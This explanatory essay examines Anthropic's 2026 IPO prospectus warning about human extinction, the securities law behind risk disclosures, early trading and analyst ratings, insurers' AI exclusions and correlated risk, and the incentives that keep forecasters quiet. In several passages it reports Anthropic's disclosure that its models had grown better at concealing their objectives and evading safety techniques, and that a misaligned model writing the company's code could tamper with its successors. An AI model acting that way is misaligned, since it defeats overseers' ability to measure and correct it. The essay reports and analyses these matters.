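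The warning commits Anthropic to very little, because it gives no date and would be true whether the chance of extinction were one in a million or Hubinger's 10%. It also ties the danger to misuse or poor safeguards, and does not address whether a careful company could lose control too. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quoted another passage with a similar condition, that the risks arise if AI is "not developed and deployed responsibly". Anthropic added in that passage that it could give "no assurance" that its efforts to reduce these risks would succeed.

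Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic acknowledged concern about existential risk even "within our organization". The company also disclosed that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that flaws could pass from one generation of models to the next and be hard to find.

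Critics disagreed about whether Anthropic's filing admitted too much or too little. The Los Angeles Times columnist read it as a warning that the company's work could lead to human extinction. The blogger Zvi complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary problem, and played down the danger "quite a lot". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing presents rogue agents, lost jobs and catastrophes as risks to Anthropic. He wants the company to publish a second document on the risks to everyone else. That might be useful, but a prospectus is meant to tell investors how they could lose money, so its focus on Anthropic's losses doesn't show that the company cares only about those.

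David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up. He called this a governance problem. Investors will have little say in governance, so someone who fears extinction can't buy shares to vote for more caution. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust chooses the majority of the board.

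### Why companies disclose so many risks

US rules require a prospectus to describe the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about undisclosed merger talks, the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size. Suppose Anthropic's lawyers thought there was a 0.1% chance each year that AI would kill everyone and so destroy the company. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is an expected loss of $1.5 billion a year, which would give them good reason to mention the risk despite its low probability.

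Leaving a risk out of a prospectus can cost far more than adding a paragraph about it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstated or omitted a material fact, and they don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has few defences, while its directors and the banks that underwrite the sale have to show that they investigated with reasonable care. Damages depend on how far the shares fall below the offer price. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83. If the price fell to $63 after an accident of a kind the company had not warned about, the buyers could claim up to $19.6 billion.

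A clear warning also protects the optimistic statements in the same document. In 1993 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by buyers of bonds that financed Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus had expressed a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, which proved wrong. But it had also explained in detail why the casino might fail, and the judges decided that no reasonable investor would have relied on the hopeful sentence alone. Congress later gave companies more protection for their forecasts but excluded initial public offerings, so a company in Anthropic's position still depends on the older court doctrine.

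Vague warnings give less protection, and shareholders can sue a company for describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 another appeals court let shareholders pursue a case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had kept referring investors to a general warning about privacy failures after its staff had found one. Anthropic's statement that its models have become better at concealing their objectives therefore deserves more weight than its warning about humanity. The statement describes the present, it could put off customers, and shareholders could sue if it were false. It is good evidence that Anthropic finds its models harder to check than before, but it doesn't show how likely this is to end in extinction.

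The State of AI pointed out in September that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk for five years with few consequences, whereas officers and directors would have to sign the prospectus. Signing makes people careful, but the law punishes them for making an investment look too safe and hardly ever for making it look too dangerous. Even a banker who thought extinction was a ridiculous idea would want the warning in the document, so we can learn very little from the warning about what Anthropic or its banks believe.

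The warning does carry some legal risk of its own. Anthropic told investors that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation", for example by an injured person who wants to prove that the company knew of them. But Anthropic had been making such statements for years, so one more adds little to the risk.

The word "existential" also gives Anthropic no legal protection, because nobody could sue after human extinction. The warnings about "catastrophic" harm, accidents at rival companies and government crackdowns can protect the company, because any of these could lower the share price, and shareholders could then sue.

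### The sale and the first weeks of trading

The banks proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share and settled on $83 on 18 November. Anthropic raised about $81 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering. WPXI reported that the shares opened the next day at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

By then investors had had more than three weeks to read the warning, and it evidently didn't deter enough of them to spoil the sale. We can't measure its effect more precisely, because the shares had never traded on an exchange before it appeared. In late October some people expected a valuation of up to $2 trillion, but the offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Fear of AI could explain part of the gap, but so could a fall in technology shares. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for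 AI trade* (2026) attributed that fall to doubts about whether spending on AI would pay off soon enough, political obstacles to data centres, and turmoil at Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lost his job shortly before the sale in what WPXI called a possible Chinese spying scandal, but he was back in the post by 23 November.

Many of the buyers weren't expressing an opinion about Anthropic. Index funds buy whatever is in the index they follow, and the research firm Intropic estimated that they would take up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. A separate private sale raised $26 billion from seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, some of it with these companies, so they had commercial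 reasons to help finance Anthropic.

The share price moved so much after the sale that even a large change in beliefs about extinction would have been hard to see. It closed at $81.92 on 24 November, 16% below its first-day close, touched $73.85 the next day and was back at around $110 by 1 December. On PitchBook's assumptions, an investor who went from ignoring extinction to accepting Hubinger's estimate would value Anthropic about 15% lower. If every shareholder had done so during those first few days, the fall would have looked much like the one that commentators attributed to a general retreat from technology shares.

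The shares closed above $100 for the first time on 30 November, as the market reacted to an essay by Dario Amodei. He again asked AI companies to pace their development, and revealed that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until January. The rise may not mean that investors were relieved by the slowdown, because there were other possible reasons for it. MarketWatch reported in *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) that traders were also expecting an announcement about cybersecurity. According to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, the index company MSCI was due to add Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which would oblige the funds that track them to buy the shares. Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the brokerage Wedbush, thought the delay would not materially affect revenue unless it grew longer.

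### What the first analysts wrote

Analysts began publishing their views as soon as the shares started trading. The table gives a selection from Asianet Newsable's *How High Can ANT Stock Go?*, *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’* (Chittum, 2026), and Mint's *Anthropic has a path to be the next Apple* and *Anthropic’s Stock Sparks Rare Divide Inside One Wall Street Firm*. The values are price targets or estimates of what a share is worth.

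| Analyst or firm | Advice | Value per share | Main reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melius | Buy | $155 within two years | Customers will use Claude more as each task gets cheaper |
| Needham | Buy | $150 | Revenue should grow by more than 150% in 2027 |
| Canaccord Genuity | Buy | $135 | Anthropic could become one of the most important suppliers of business technology |
| Citizens | Buy | $125 | Claude helps to build its own successor |
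| Baird | Buy | $125 | Businesses like Claude, and new models keep coming |
| CLSA | Hold | $105 | Investors have only "a narrow path to win" |
| Morningstar | None reported | $92 | Falling sales would make the computing bills hard to manage |
| Aswath Damodaran, New York University | None reported | $76 | Data centres will cost more and regulation will tighten |
| Felix Wang, Hedgeye | Bet on a fall | $59 | Data centres are getting harder to finance, and demand may not last |

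None of these reasons concerns human extinction. Baird's analysts came closest in tone when they called the company "a vehicle for our boldest dreams and deepest fears", but the fears they listed were about construction, debt, government, security and the price of using AI. CLSA's analyst called Anthropic "both creator and destroyer", but his worst case was that it would follow AOL, which dominated internet access in the 1990s and then declined. Ken Mahoney, a fund manager who warned investors against buying, also worried about cost. He cited an estimate that Anthropic would need more than $600 billion in annual revenue to earn an adequate return on its commitments. Goldman Sachs forecasts $136 billion for 2027.

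Citizens recommended the shares partly because Claude was helping to build its successor. In September 2026 Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code. Anthropic had also listed this work among the dangers, warning that a misaligned model could use it to tamper with later models. Citizens and Anthropic could both be right, but only the benefit is likely to affect profits within the period of a price target. Damodaran allowed for tighter regulation, which other people's fear of AI could bring about.

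The full research notes may well mention existential risk. US brokerage rules require analysts who publish a price target to explain fairly what could keep the shares from reaching it, and copying a sentence from the prospectus is an easy way to comply. A copied sentence would be weak evidence for the same reason the prospectus sentence is.

The success of the sale doesn't show that buyers dismissed the warning, since extinction would also wipe out anything else they might have bought. In a Stocktwits poll, 68% of about 17,500 votes were for avoiding the shares on their debut. Fear of extinction probably doesn't explain that result, because the users quoted in Asianet Newsable's report were waiting for a lower price, such as $65, or preferred other companies.

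### What insurers refuse to cover

Insurers can't treat danger from AI as lightly as share buyers can, because they have to pay for accidents that fall short of extinction. Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too great for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover.

Many insurers were already trying to avoid smaller losses. Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude harm arising from generative AI. Insurers can add them to general liability cover, which pays when a business injures someone, damages their property or, in some cases, defames them. The broadest clause removes all of this cover if generative AI was involved, and a narrower one removes only cover for defamation and similar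 claims. Several large insurers, including AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, have also asked state regulators to approve their own exclusions, according to Hindustan Times. AIG said in November 2025 that it had no immediate plans to use the wording it had filed.

These exclusions concern chatbots that slander people, give dangerous advice or help to design faulty products. They don't show that insurers expect AI to cause extinction. No insurer would ever have to pay for extinction, so an insurer who thought it likely would have no reason to exclude it.

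Exclusions aren't reliable forecasts of those losses either. In the late 1990s Insurance Services Office wrote exclusions for the "millennium bug", which people feared would make computers fail when the year changed to 2000, and very little happened. In 2006 it wrote one for losses caused by viruses and bacteria. Fourteen years later Covid closed businesses across the country, and many courts relied on that exclusion to reject the owners' claims. In both cases insurers were avoiding losses they didn't know how to estimate.

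Hindustan Times explains this with the economist's distinction between risk, where people can put numbers on the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they can't. AI is new, there are few past claims to learn from, and neither buyers nor sellers know what a policy should cost. If an insurer assumes a 1% chance of a claim and the real chance is 10%, it may go bankrupt. If it charges for 10% to be safe, careful businesses won't buy, and most of its remaining customers will be those that suspect their own systems are dangerous.

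### Why a shared fault is worse than one large loss

Insurers can cope with very large losses. Natural disasters have cost them more than $100 billion in each of several recent years. They find it much harder to cope with the risk that thousands of customers will claim for the same reason at the same time.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It expects 100 claims, costing $100 million. If the claims are independent, like fires in different towns, there will almost always be between 70 and 130 of them, so the insurer needs about $130 million on hand. Now suppose all 10,000 customers rely on the same AI model, and the only danger is a fault in it that would hit them all. Each customer still has a 1% chance of a loss, and the expected cost is still $100 million. But the insurer now pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10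 billion in the other, so it needs $10 billion on hand.

Whoever puts up that money wants a return for risking it. If they require 5% a year on whatever the premiums don't cover, then the total premium *P*, in millions of dollars, is

*P* = 100 + 0.05 × (*M* − *P*)

where *M* is the amount the insurer needs on hand. With independent claims, each customer pays about $10,100. With the shared fault, each pays about $57,100 for cover against an average loss of $10,000, and many would rather go without.

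A single factory worth $10 billion is easier to insure than the 10,000 policies. Insurers know the most they could lose on the factory, and a hundred of them can take $100 million each and balance it against unrelated risks. A fault in a popular AI model could hit the customers of all hundred insurers at once, so sharing the risk wouldn't reduce the danger much, and none of them knows how large the total loss could be. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to thousands of losses.

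Start-ups have begun to sell some of the cover that other insurers exclude, though Hindustan Times called them "piddling in size relative to the task". Armilla, a Canadian company backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, tests a customer's AI system and pays for certain losses if it later performs worse than expected, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose founders include an early Anthropic employee, combines insurance with a safety standard that customers have to meet. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018. These products work because the failures are measurable and the policies limit the payment.

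### How governments made other dangers insurable

In the 1950s, when American companies were planning their first commercial nuclear reactors, private insurers would jointly cover only $60 million of damage per plant. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident could destroy up to $7 billion of property. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that year. It added $500 million of government money and limited the industry's total liability to $560 million, so victims of the worst accident would have borne most of the cost unless Congress helped them. Today the owner of each reactor buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors have to contribute, which brings the total coverage to about $16 billion.

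Before the attacks of September 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them more than $30 billion, and most state regulators then allowed them to exclude terrorism. In November 2002 Congress required insurers to offer the cover again and promised to pay most of the cost of a very large attack. Under the terms in force since 2020, an insurer pays losses up to 20% of its annual premiums for the relevant types of policy, plus a fifth of anything above that. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $1 billion of losses would pay $360 million, and the government would pay the other $640 million. The scheme applies only to attacks that cost the industry more than $200 million, and total payments stop at $100 billion a year.

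Insurers began covering terrorism again after November 2002 because the Treasury had agreed to take the largest losses, not because attacks had become easier to predict. They had stopped because nobody would take those losses. If Congress did the same for AI, insurers might drop today's exclusions without anyone having changed their mind about how dangerous AI is.

A scheme like the one for reactors could work for AI accidents of a similar size. Five leading developers would each have to promise about $3 billion to match the reactor scheme's $16 billion, which Anthropic could easily afford after its share sale. But a limit on liability would reduce what a developer stands to lose from carelessness. Critics have made the same objection to the nuclear scheme for decades. The government could keep its promise to pay after a disaster that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but not after one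 that destroyed the government.

Such a scheme would at least create a price that economists could study. Insurers required to cover the first few hundred million dollars of damage from an AI accident would have to set a premium, and a sharp rise in premiums would show that they had become more worried about survivable accidents.

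## Incentives that shape these views

An insurer that charges too little to cover AI accidents loses money and raises its prices, but a forecaster who wrongly dismisses extinction is never corrected, because nobody survives to point out the mistake. Forecasters therefore have a professional incentive to stay silent about the risk, whatever they privately believe.

### The payoff from a warning

Suppose a bank economist is deciding whether to warn clients that AI may kill everyone by 2036. A false alarm would damage her reputation by an amount *L*, and an unharmed reputation counts as zero.

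| | AI kills everyone | Humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| She warns | 0: nobody is left to admire her foresight | −*L*: clients remember a false alarm |
| She says nothing | 0: nobody is left to blame her | 0: nothing changes |

If AI kills everyone, it makes no difference to an analyst's reputation whether she warned about it, so her choice depends only on what happens if humanity survives. If the chance of extinction is *p*, and a warning would damage her reputation by *L* if humanity survives, then warning has an expected value to her of −(1 − *p*) × *L*, while silence has a value of zero. Silence is therefore better for her reputation whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 99%.

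If humanity survives, that hardly proves wrong a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance, but even a fair scoring system would rank her below a colleague who said 0%. Forecasting tournaments commonly penalise people by the square of their error, so her penalty would be 0.1², or 0.01, and her colleague's would be zero. Normally the colleague would risk a large penalty if the event happened. After extinction nobody would be left to impose it, so 0% is the best answer for anyone who cares only about their score. For questions that would take decades to settle, the organisers of the 2022 tournament also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. They could check those predictions within months, but this method rewards judging the consensus well, and the consensus may be wrong.

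The calculation changes if a smaller disaster could vindicate her. Suppose there is a probability *q* that AI causes a catastrophe that people survive, such as a pandemic from a virus designed with its help, and that having warned of it would bring her a gain *G*. A warning now pays if

*q* × *G* > (1 − *p* − *q*) × *L*

If *G* is five times *L* and she puts extinction at 10%, she should speak up when *q* is above 15%. If she thinks extinction is impossible, the threshold rises only to 16.7%. Her view of extinction barely affects the decision, which depends mostly on whether she expects something terrible but survivable to come first. Someone who expects AI to take over suddenly, without earlier accidents, has the least to gain by saying so.

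The date of a forecast also affects how much the forecaster risks by making it. Berezin, who has published extinction forecasts for ten years, put little of his reputation at risk with a date of 2290, but he risked more when he moved it to mid-century.

People also warn because they want to save lives, a motive the table leaves out. US agencies value preventing one death at $10 million. At that rate, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion is worth a cent to one economist and about $3.4 million to all Americans together. If she cares about other people and thinks a warning might help even that much, she has a good reason to give one. If the warning works, however, the disaster doesn't happen and she looks as if she raised a false alarm.

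### Safety in agreement

A forecaster who misses a survivable disaster can share the blame if everyone else missed it too. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed why managers who care about their reputations may copy others and ignore their own information. In their model, able managers tend to see the same evidence, while less able ones see random noise. A mistake that two managers share can therefore look like bad luck, but a manager who is wrong alone looks incompetent. Moreno de Barreda (2011) calls this "share the blame" in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*.

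Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, found that people can herd even when able forecasters' errors are unrelated. In an example built on their model, half of all analysts are able and read the evidence correctly 80% of the time. The other half are right only half the time, so an analyst picked at random is right 65% of the time. Analysts don't know which kind they are, and everyone initially believes there is a 55% chance that AI is harmless.

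After the first analyst reports reassuring evidence, the probability that AI is harmless rises to 69%. The second finds worrying evidence, which brings her own estimate back down to 55%. She still thinks AI is more likely to be harmless than not, and clients will think better of her if her forecast comes true, so she agrees with the first. The third realises that the second would have agreed whatever she had found, so he learns nothing from her forecast and faces the same choice she did. A hundred analysts could agree in this way based on one person's evidence.

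In the model, clients eventually learn whether a forecast was right. But if the alternative to "harmless" is extinction, no clients would survive to see that forecast proved wrong. The second analyst should then say "harmless" even if she thinks that outcome is unlikely.

There is evidence that analysts can lose their jobs for dissenting. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over forecasts that departed from the consensus, even when their forecasts were equally accurate. Other researchers have found similar patterns among fund managers and macroeconomic forecasters. These findings suggest that a junior analyst would hesitate to predict an existential catastrophe from AI, but nobody has studied that directly, and all this work is about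 forecasts that people could check within a year or so.

### Analysts whose employers want the business

Analysts at investment banks have a further reason for caution, because the companies they write about may also be their employer's clients. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. The banks that organised these share sales could not publish opinions on the shares for 25 days afterwards. In the following month, analysts at the lead banks issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other firms.

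Over two years from the first day of trading, the lead banks' recommendations trailed other analysts' by more than 50 percentage points, which is evidence against the idea that the lead banks' analysts simply knew the companies better. Part of this gap had opened before the analysts made their recommendations. Shares recommended by the lead banks had typically been falling for the previous 30 days, while those recommended by other firms had been rising, which fits the suspicion that banks were trying to prop up their clients' shares. Worse judgment alone doesn't explain the gap, since 12 of 14 brokers did better with recommendations of companies that were not their clients.

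Investors partly allowed for this bias. Shares rose by 2.7% when a lead bank's analyst recommended them and by 4.4% when another firm's did. *Conflict or Credibility* defends the practice, arguing that favourable research let banks pass on good inside information that a company could not put in a prospectus without risking lawsuits from buyers. That may explain some of the recommendations, but probably not most of them, given the poor returns in Michaely and Womack's sample.

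The paper also quotes a Morgan Stanley memo that the Wall Street Journal published in 1992: "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". An analyst who followed that policy could hardly write that a client's product might cause human extinction.

Banks can reward analysts for optimism without an explicit policy. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) tracked the careers and profit forecasts of about 12,000 analysts between 1983 and 2000. The study had no data on pay, so it used moves to more or less prestigious firms to measure career success. Very accurate analysts were 52% more likely than others to move up. But among analysts of equal accuracy, those who were often more optimistic than the consensus were 90% more likely to move up. If 10% of other analysts moved up, for example, 19% of the optimists would. Accuracy mattered less for analysts who covered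 companies their own bank had taken public, and for all analysts during the share boom of the late 1990s.

In a settlement with regulators that began in 2003, twelve large banks agreed to stop tying analysts' pay to investment banking revenue. *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) found that analysts' bias towards clients then fell substantially at these banks but persisted at others. This is good evidence that the settlement helped, since analysts at both groups of banks faced the same market conditions. But according to a 2016 doctoral thesis, *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures*, the settlement also caused many of the most highly rated analysts to leave the business.

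Analysts who forecast bank profits also favored banks that might later hire them, according to *Career concerns of banking analysts*. Their first forecast of the year for such a bank was relatively optimistic, and their last was relatively pessimistic, which made it easier for the bank to beat. This pattern grew stronger after the settlement, and the analysts who showed it most were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

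Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were among the twelve, according to an official's statement published by Mondo Visione. On 5 December 2025 the SEC, the US markets regulator, consented to ending the settlement's remaining obligations. A judge granted the request in Morgan Stanley's case, according to NYU Law. Separate industry rules still restrict how banks pay their analysts.

Less than a year later, the two banks led Anthropic's share sale and earned over $110 million each, Hindustan Times reported. Banks that had no part in the sale also have something to gain, because OpenAI may go public as soon as next year. Agrawal and Chen (2008) point out in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* that a bank may want future business from a company that isn't yet a client.

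The fees give these banks a motive to avoid alarming investors, but nobody has shown that the fees affect what analysts write about extinction. They may not even discourage analysts from warning about it. Anthropic had already mentioned existential risk in its prospectus, so an analyst who repeated the warning would not have contradicted the client. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence also thought talk of danger could help AI companies sell their products. Underwriters' analysts usually wait several weeks before writing about a new share, so the analysts who rated Anthropic in its first days of trading probably worked mostly for firms that had no part in the sale. None of the reasons reported for their ratings concerned extinction, which suggests that analysts would ignore the subject even without the fees.

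### Fund managers and other people's money

A fund manager earns no underwriting fees, but she has to explain her results to clients who compare them with a market index. Suppose she is so worried about AI that she keeps a fifth of her fund in cash. If the index returns 10% a year and cash returns 4%, her fund returns 8.8%. After ten years her clients have about 10% less than they would have had in an index fund, and many will have left long before then. Like the forecaster, she is better off preparing for disasters her clients would survive, such as a market crash, because only then could she benefit from being proved right.

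Managers are also partly protected from the losses they cause. For example, the manager of a $1 billion hedge fund might keep 20% of any profit but not have to pay for losses. If he makes a bet with a 90% chance of gaining 10% and a 10% chance of losing everything, the fund loses $10 million on average before his fee, but he makes an average of $18 million. Similarly, a manager who sells insurance against market crashes collects premiums every year and looks skilful until a crash comes. In a model by Di Maggio (2015), a manager's reputation and the pay for selling such insurance reinforce each other, which worsens the conflict between managers and their clients.

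Limited liability protects shareholders in the same way. If we value each American life at $10 million, losing the entire US population would cost about $3,400 trillion. Anthropic's shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, which totaled $1.5 trillion at the offer price. A risk could therefore be worth taking for the company but far too large for everyone else.

This explains the neglect of survivable disasters better than the neglect of extinction. Managers and shareholders have a strong personal reason to avoid extinction, since it would kill them too. But one manager who sells her AI shares won't noticeably reduce the danger, so she would sacrifice her career without making herself safer.

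### What economists can publish

Academic economists can write about the distant future without losing clients, but they need journals to accept their papers. In *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics*, Akerlof (2020) argues that the profession rewards "hard" research, roughly the kind that yields precise results from models and data, and penalises "soft" research. He argues that economists therefore neglect important subjects that are difficult to study in a hard way. Akerlof, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics, wants journals and university departments to be much more tolerant in what they publish and whom they promote.

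Akerlof's argument fits extinction well, though his article isn't about AI. An economist who wants a permanent job can measure how much faster call-centre workers answer questions with a chatbot, but she has no data from which to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Leigh blames the discipline's tools for its silence on extinction, and Akerlof gives a reason why economists keep using them.

Jones assumed a hazard rate for extinction and derived exact results from it, and a leading journal published the paper. Publishing incentives may help explain why most economic models of extinction take the probability as given. Another, more innocent explanation is that economists know they have no expertise in how AI systems fail, so they leave estimating the probability to others. Either way, the small number of papers on extinction is weak evidence of how likely economists think it is.

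Research funding can also affect which questions economists study, even if it doesn't influence their conclusions. In 2025 Anthropic began offering grants of up to $50,000 for research on how AI affects work and the economy. If companies pay for studies of jobs and productivity, economists will produce more of them and have less time to study existential risk.

### Who gains from alarm

The payoff table assumes that a warning brings no reward until the outcome is known, but some people profit as soon as they give one. If a warning brings in subscribers, speaking fees or grants worth *A*, giving it is worthwhile whenever *A* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *L*. For an analyst at a bank, *A* is small and *L* is large, while the reverse may be true for an independent writer. We should therefore expect banks to say little about the risk and newsletters to warn of it often, whether it is 0.1% or 30%.

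Frightening forecasts about AI can sell. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, became a New York Times bestseller. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued for a crash programme on alignment, published a series of essays in 2024 on the approach and dangers of superintelligence. He then started a hedge fund, which a year later was managing more than $1.5 billion. Reassuring forecasts also sell, and Swedroe and Klement, who both wrote for investors about Karger and colleagues' survey, told them to expect less upheaval than others were predicting.

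AI companies have a more obvious interest in sounding dangerous, because a machine that could destroy humanity must be extraordinarily powerful. In a blog post, *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) remarks that the subject returned to the news just as AI companies were about to sell shares. He also wonders why the alarm is about AI when, in many of the scenarios, a virus or a nuclear weapon does the killing. He argues that people who were serious about engineered viruses would be demanding better public health institutions. A cynic could add that public health spending would not raise Anthropic's share price. But people at AI companies may talk about AI because it is what they know, and Benthall concedes that the concern long predates the share sales and motivated many of the companies' founders. He supports regulation of AI and admits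 that he may benefit from the fear himself.

The idea that AI threatens humanity is also older than the AI companies, so marketing can't explain where it came from, though it might explain why companies repeat the warning so often and why they do so before a share sale. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing, who had no commercial interest in the matter, said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

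A motive to exaggerate makes a warning weaker evidence without making it evidence of the opposite. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that an executive truly believes AI is an existential danger. If he believes it, he will say so with probability 90%. If he doesn't, he might still say so for publicity, with probability 60%. After hearing his warning, you should put the chance that he believes it at

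0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

If publicity were worthless to him and a non-believer would issue the warning only 5% of the time, the chance that he believes it would be 67%. His motive makes the warning much weaker evidence, but hearing it still shouldn't lower your estimate below the 10% you started with. The same reasoning applies to an analyst whose bank would lose business if he said that AI was dangerous. His calm is weak evidence that he believes AI is safe, and even weaker evidence that it is.

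Safety researchers have financial incentives too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on reducing the risks of advanced AI. Carlsmith wrote his six-step estimate while working there, and the foundation has also supported the Forecasting Research Institute. A safety researcher who concluded that the danger was negligible would weaken the case for funding her own field. People who never saw a danger are also less likely to have joined the field.

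Such funders do sometimes pay for unwelcome answers. In its 2023 essay contest on AI risk, Open Philanthropy gave one of its two top prizes, worth $50,000, to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish for arguing that low interest rates counted against transformative AI arriving soon. A second prize went to an essay that put the chance of an AI hiding its real goals during training, a much-feared failure, at below 1%. These prizes show that a sceptic could win the foundation's money, though not that its grants as a whole are unbiased.

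Anthropic's success may soon complicate these incentives. Its seven founders are each worth more than $20 billion and have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, according to Hindustan Times. That comes to over $112 billion. Even 1% of that would be a very large sum for a field as small as AI risk research, and researchers who hoped for some of it might hesitate to criticise Anthropic. The pledge leaves each founder with more than $4 billion, so it reduces their personal interest in the share price without removing it.

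### People who paid to speak

The marketing theory doesn't fit people who lost money by warning about AI, though some of them lost less than their admirers suggest. Coxon is a fairly strong counterexample because he gave up his unvested Anthropic shares, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. On the day Anthropic went public, he protested outside its headquarters, calling for a ban on AI that improves itself.

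Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares, so he didn't have to give them up. His refusal is still evidence of his sincerity, because he expected to lose the shares when he made the decision.

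Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 is weaker evidence. He said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, but he was 75, gave his age as another reason for leaving, and had sold his company to Google ten years earlier for $44 million. Ian Hogarth sold AI holdings so that he could work for the British government, but he kept the proceeds and gave up only the holdings' later rise in value.

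These sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that the world would end on 21 May. Coxon and Kokotajlo had far better information about AI than Fitzpatrick had about Judgment Day, and that information is a better reason to listen to them than the money they were willing to lose. Many of their colleagues had similar information and stayed. Some of them probably think the risk is small, while others, like Hubinger, think it is large.

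### Why 10% doesn't feel frightening

Incentives affect what people say, but many professionals may not feel much alarm to begin with. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, asks readers to imagine a new kind of nuclear power that would provide cheap energy for the whole world but have a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years. He thinks most of us would refuse it. Hubinger estimates the risk from AI at more than 10% within ten years, and development continues.

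Wiggins, who writes about how investors behave, attributes the difference to the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by the feelings it provokes. The word "nuclear" brings bombs and meltdowns to mind, whereas most people know AI as something that makes everyday life a little easier. A bare probability, or a bland term like p(doom), doesn't change that feeling. He sees the same habit in investing, where a bad quarter feels more dangerous than failing to stay invested for the long term, although the latter does more harm to most investors.

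Wiggins weakens the thought experiment by telling readers that the 10% is true, because people who hear Hubinger's number can doubt it. Wiggins accepts that some people are calm because they find the claims preposterous, but doesn't report any experiment that separates disbelief from a lack of feeling. Cheap energy is also a smaller benefit than some people expect from AI. Someone who hopes AI will cure most diseases might accept a risk that they would refuse for lower electricity bills.

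Researchers could try to separate these explanations. If analysts are afraid but keep quiet to protect their careers, they should give much higher probabilities of extinction in an anonymous survey than in public. If the danger doesn't feel real to them, they might give a high probability even in private and still save for retirement as if it were zero. If they don't believe the warnings, their private estimates should be low. The effect of wording in the AI Impacts survey is some evidence that imagination matters, but nobody has run a similar test on analysts or fund managers.

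Wiggins expects attitudes to change only after AI disrupts people's lives, for example by causing a long power cut or a serious data breach. Analysts would then have a vivid memory of the event and a professional reason to discuss the danger, because clients would be asking about it. But a power cut would be very weak evidence about the chance of extinction, so analysts' fear after one might be no better a guide to the risk than their present calm.
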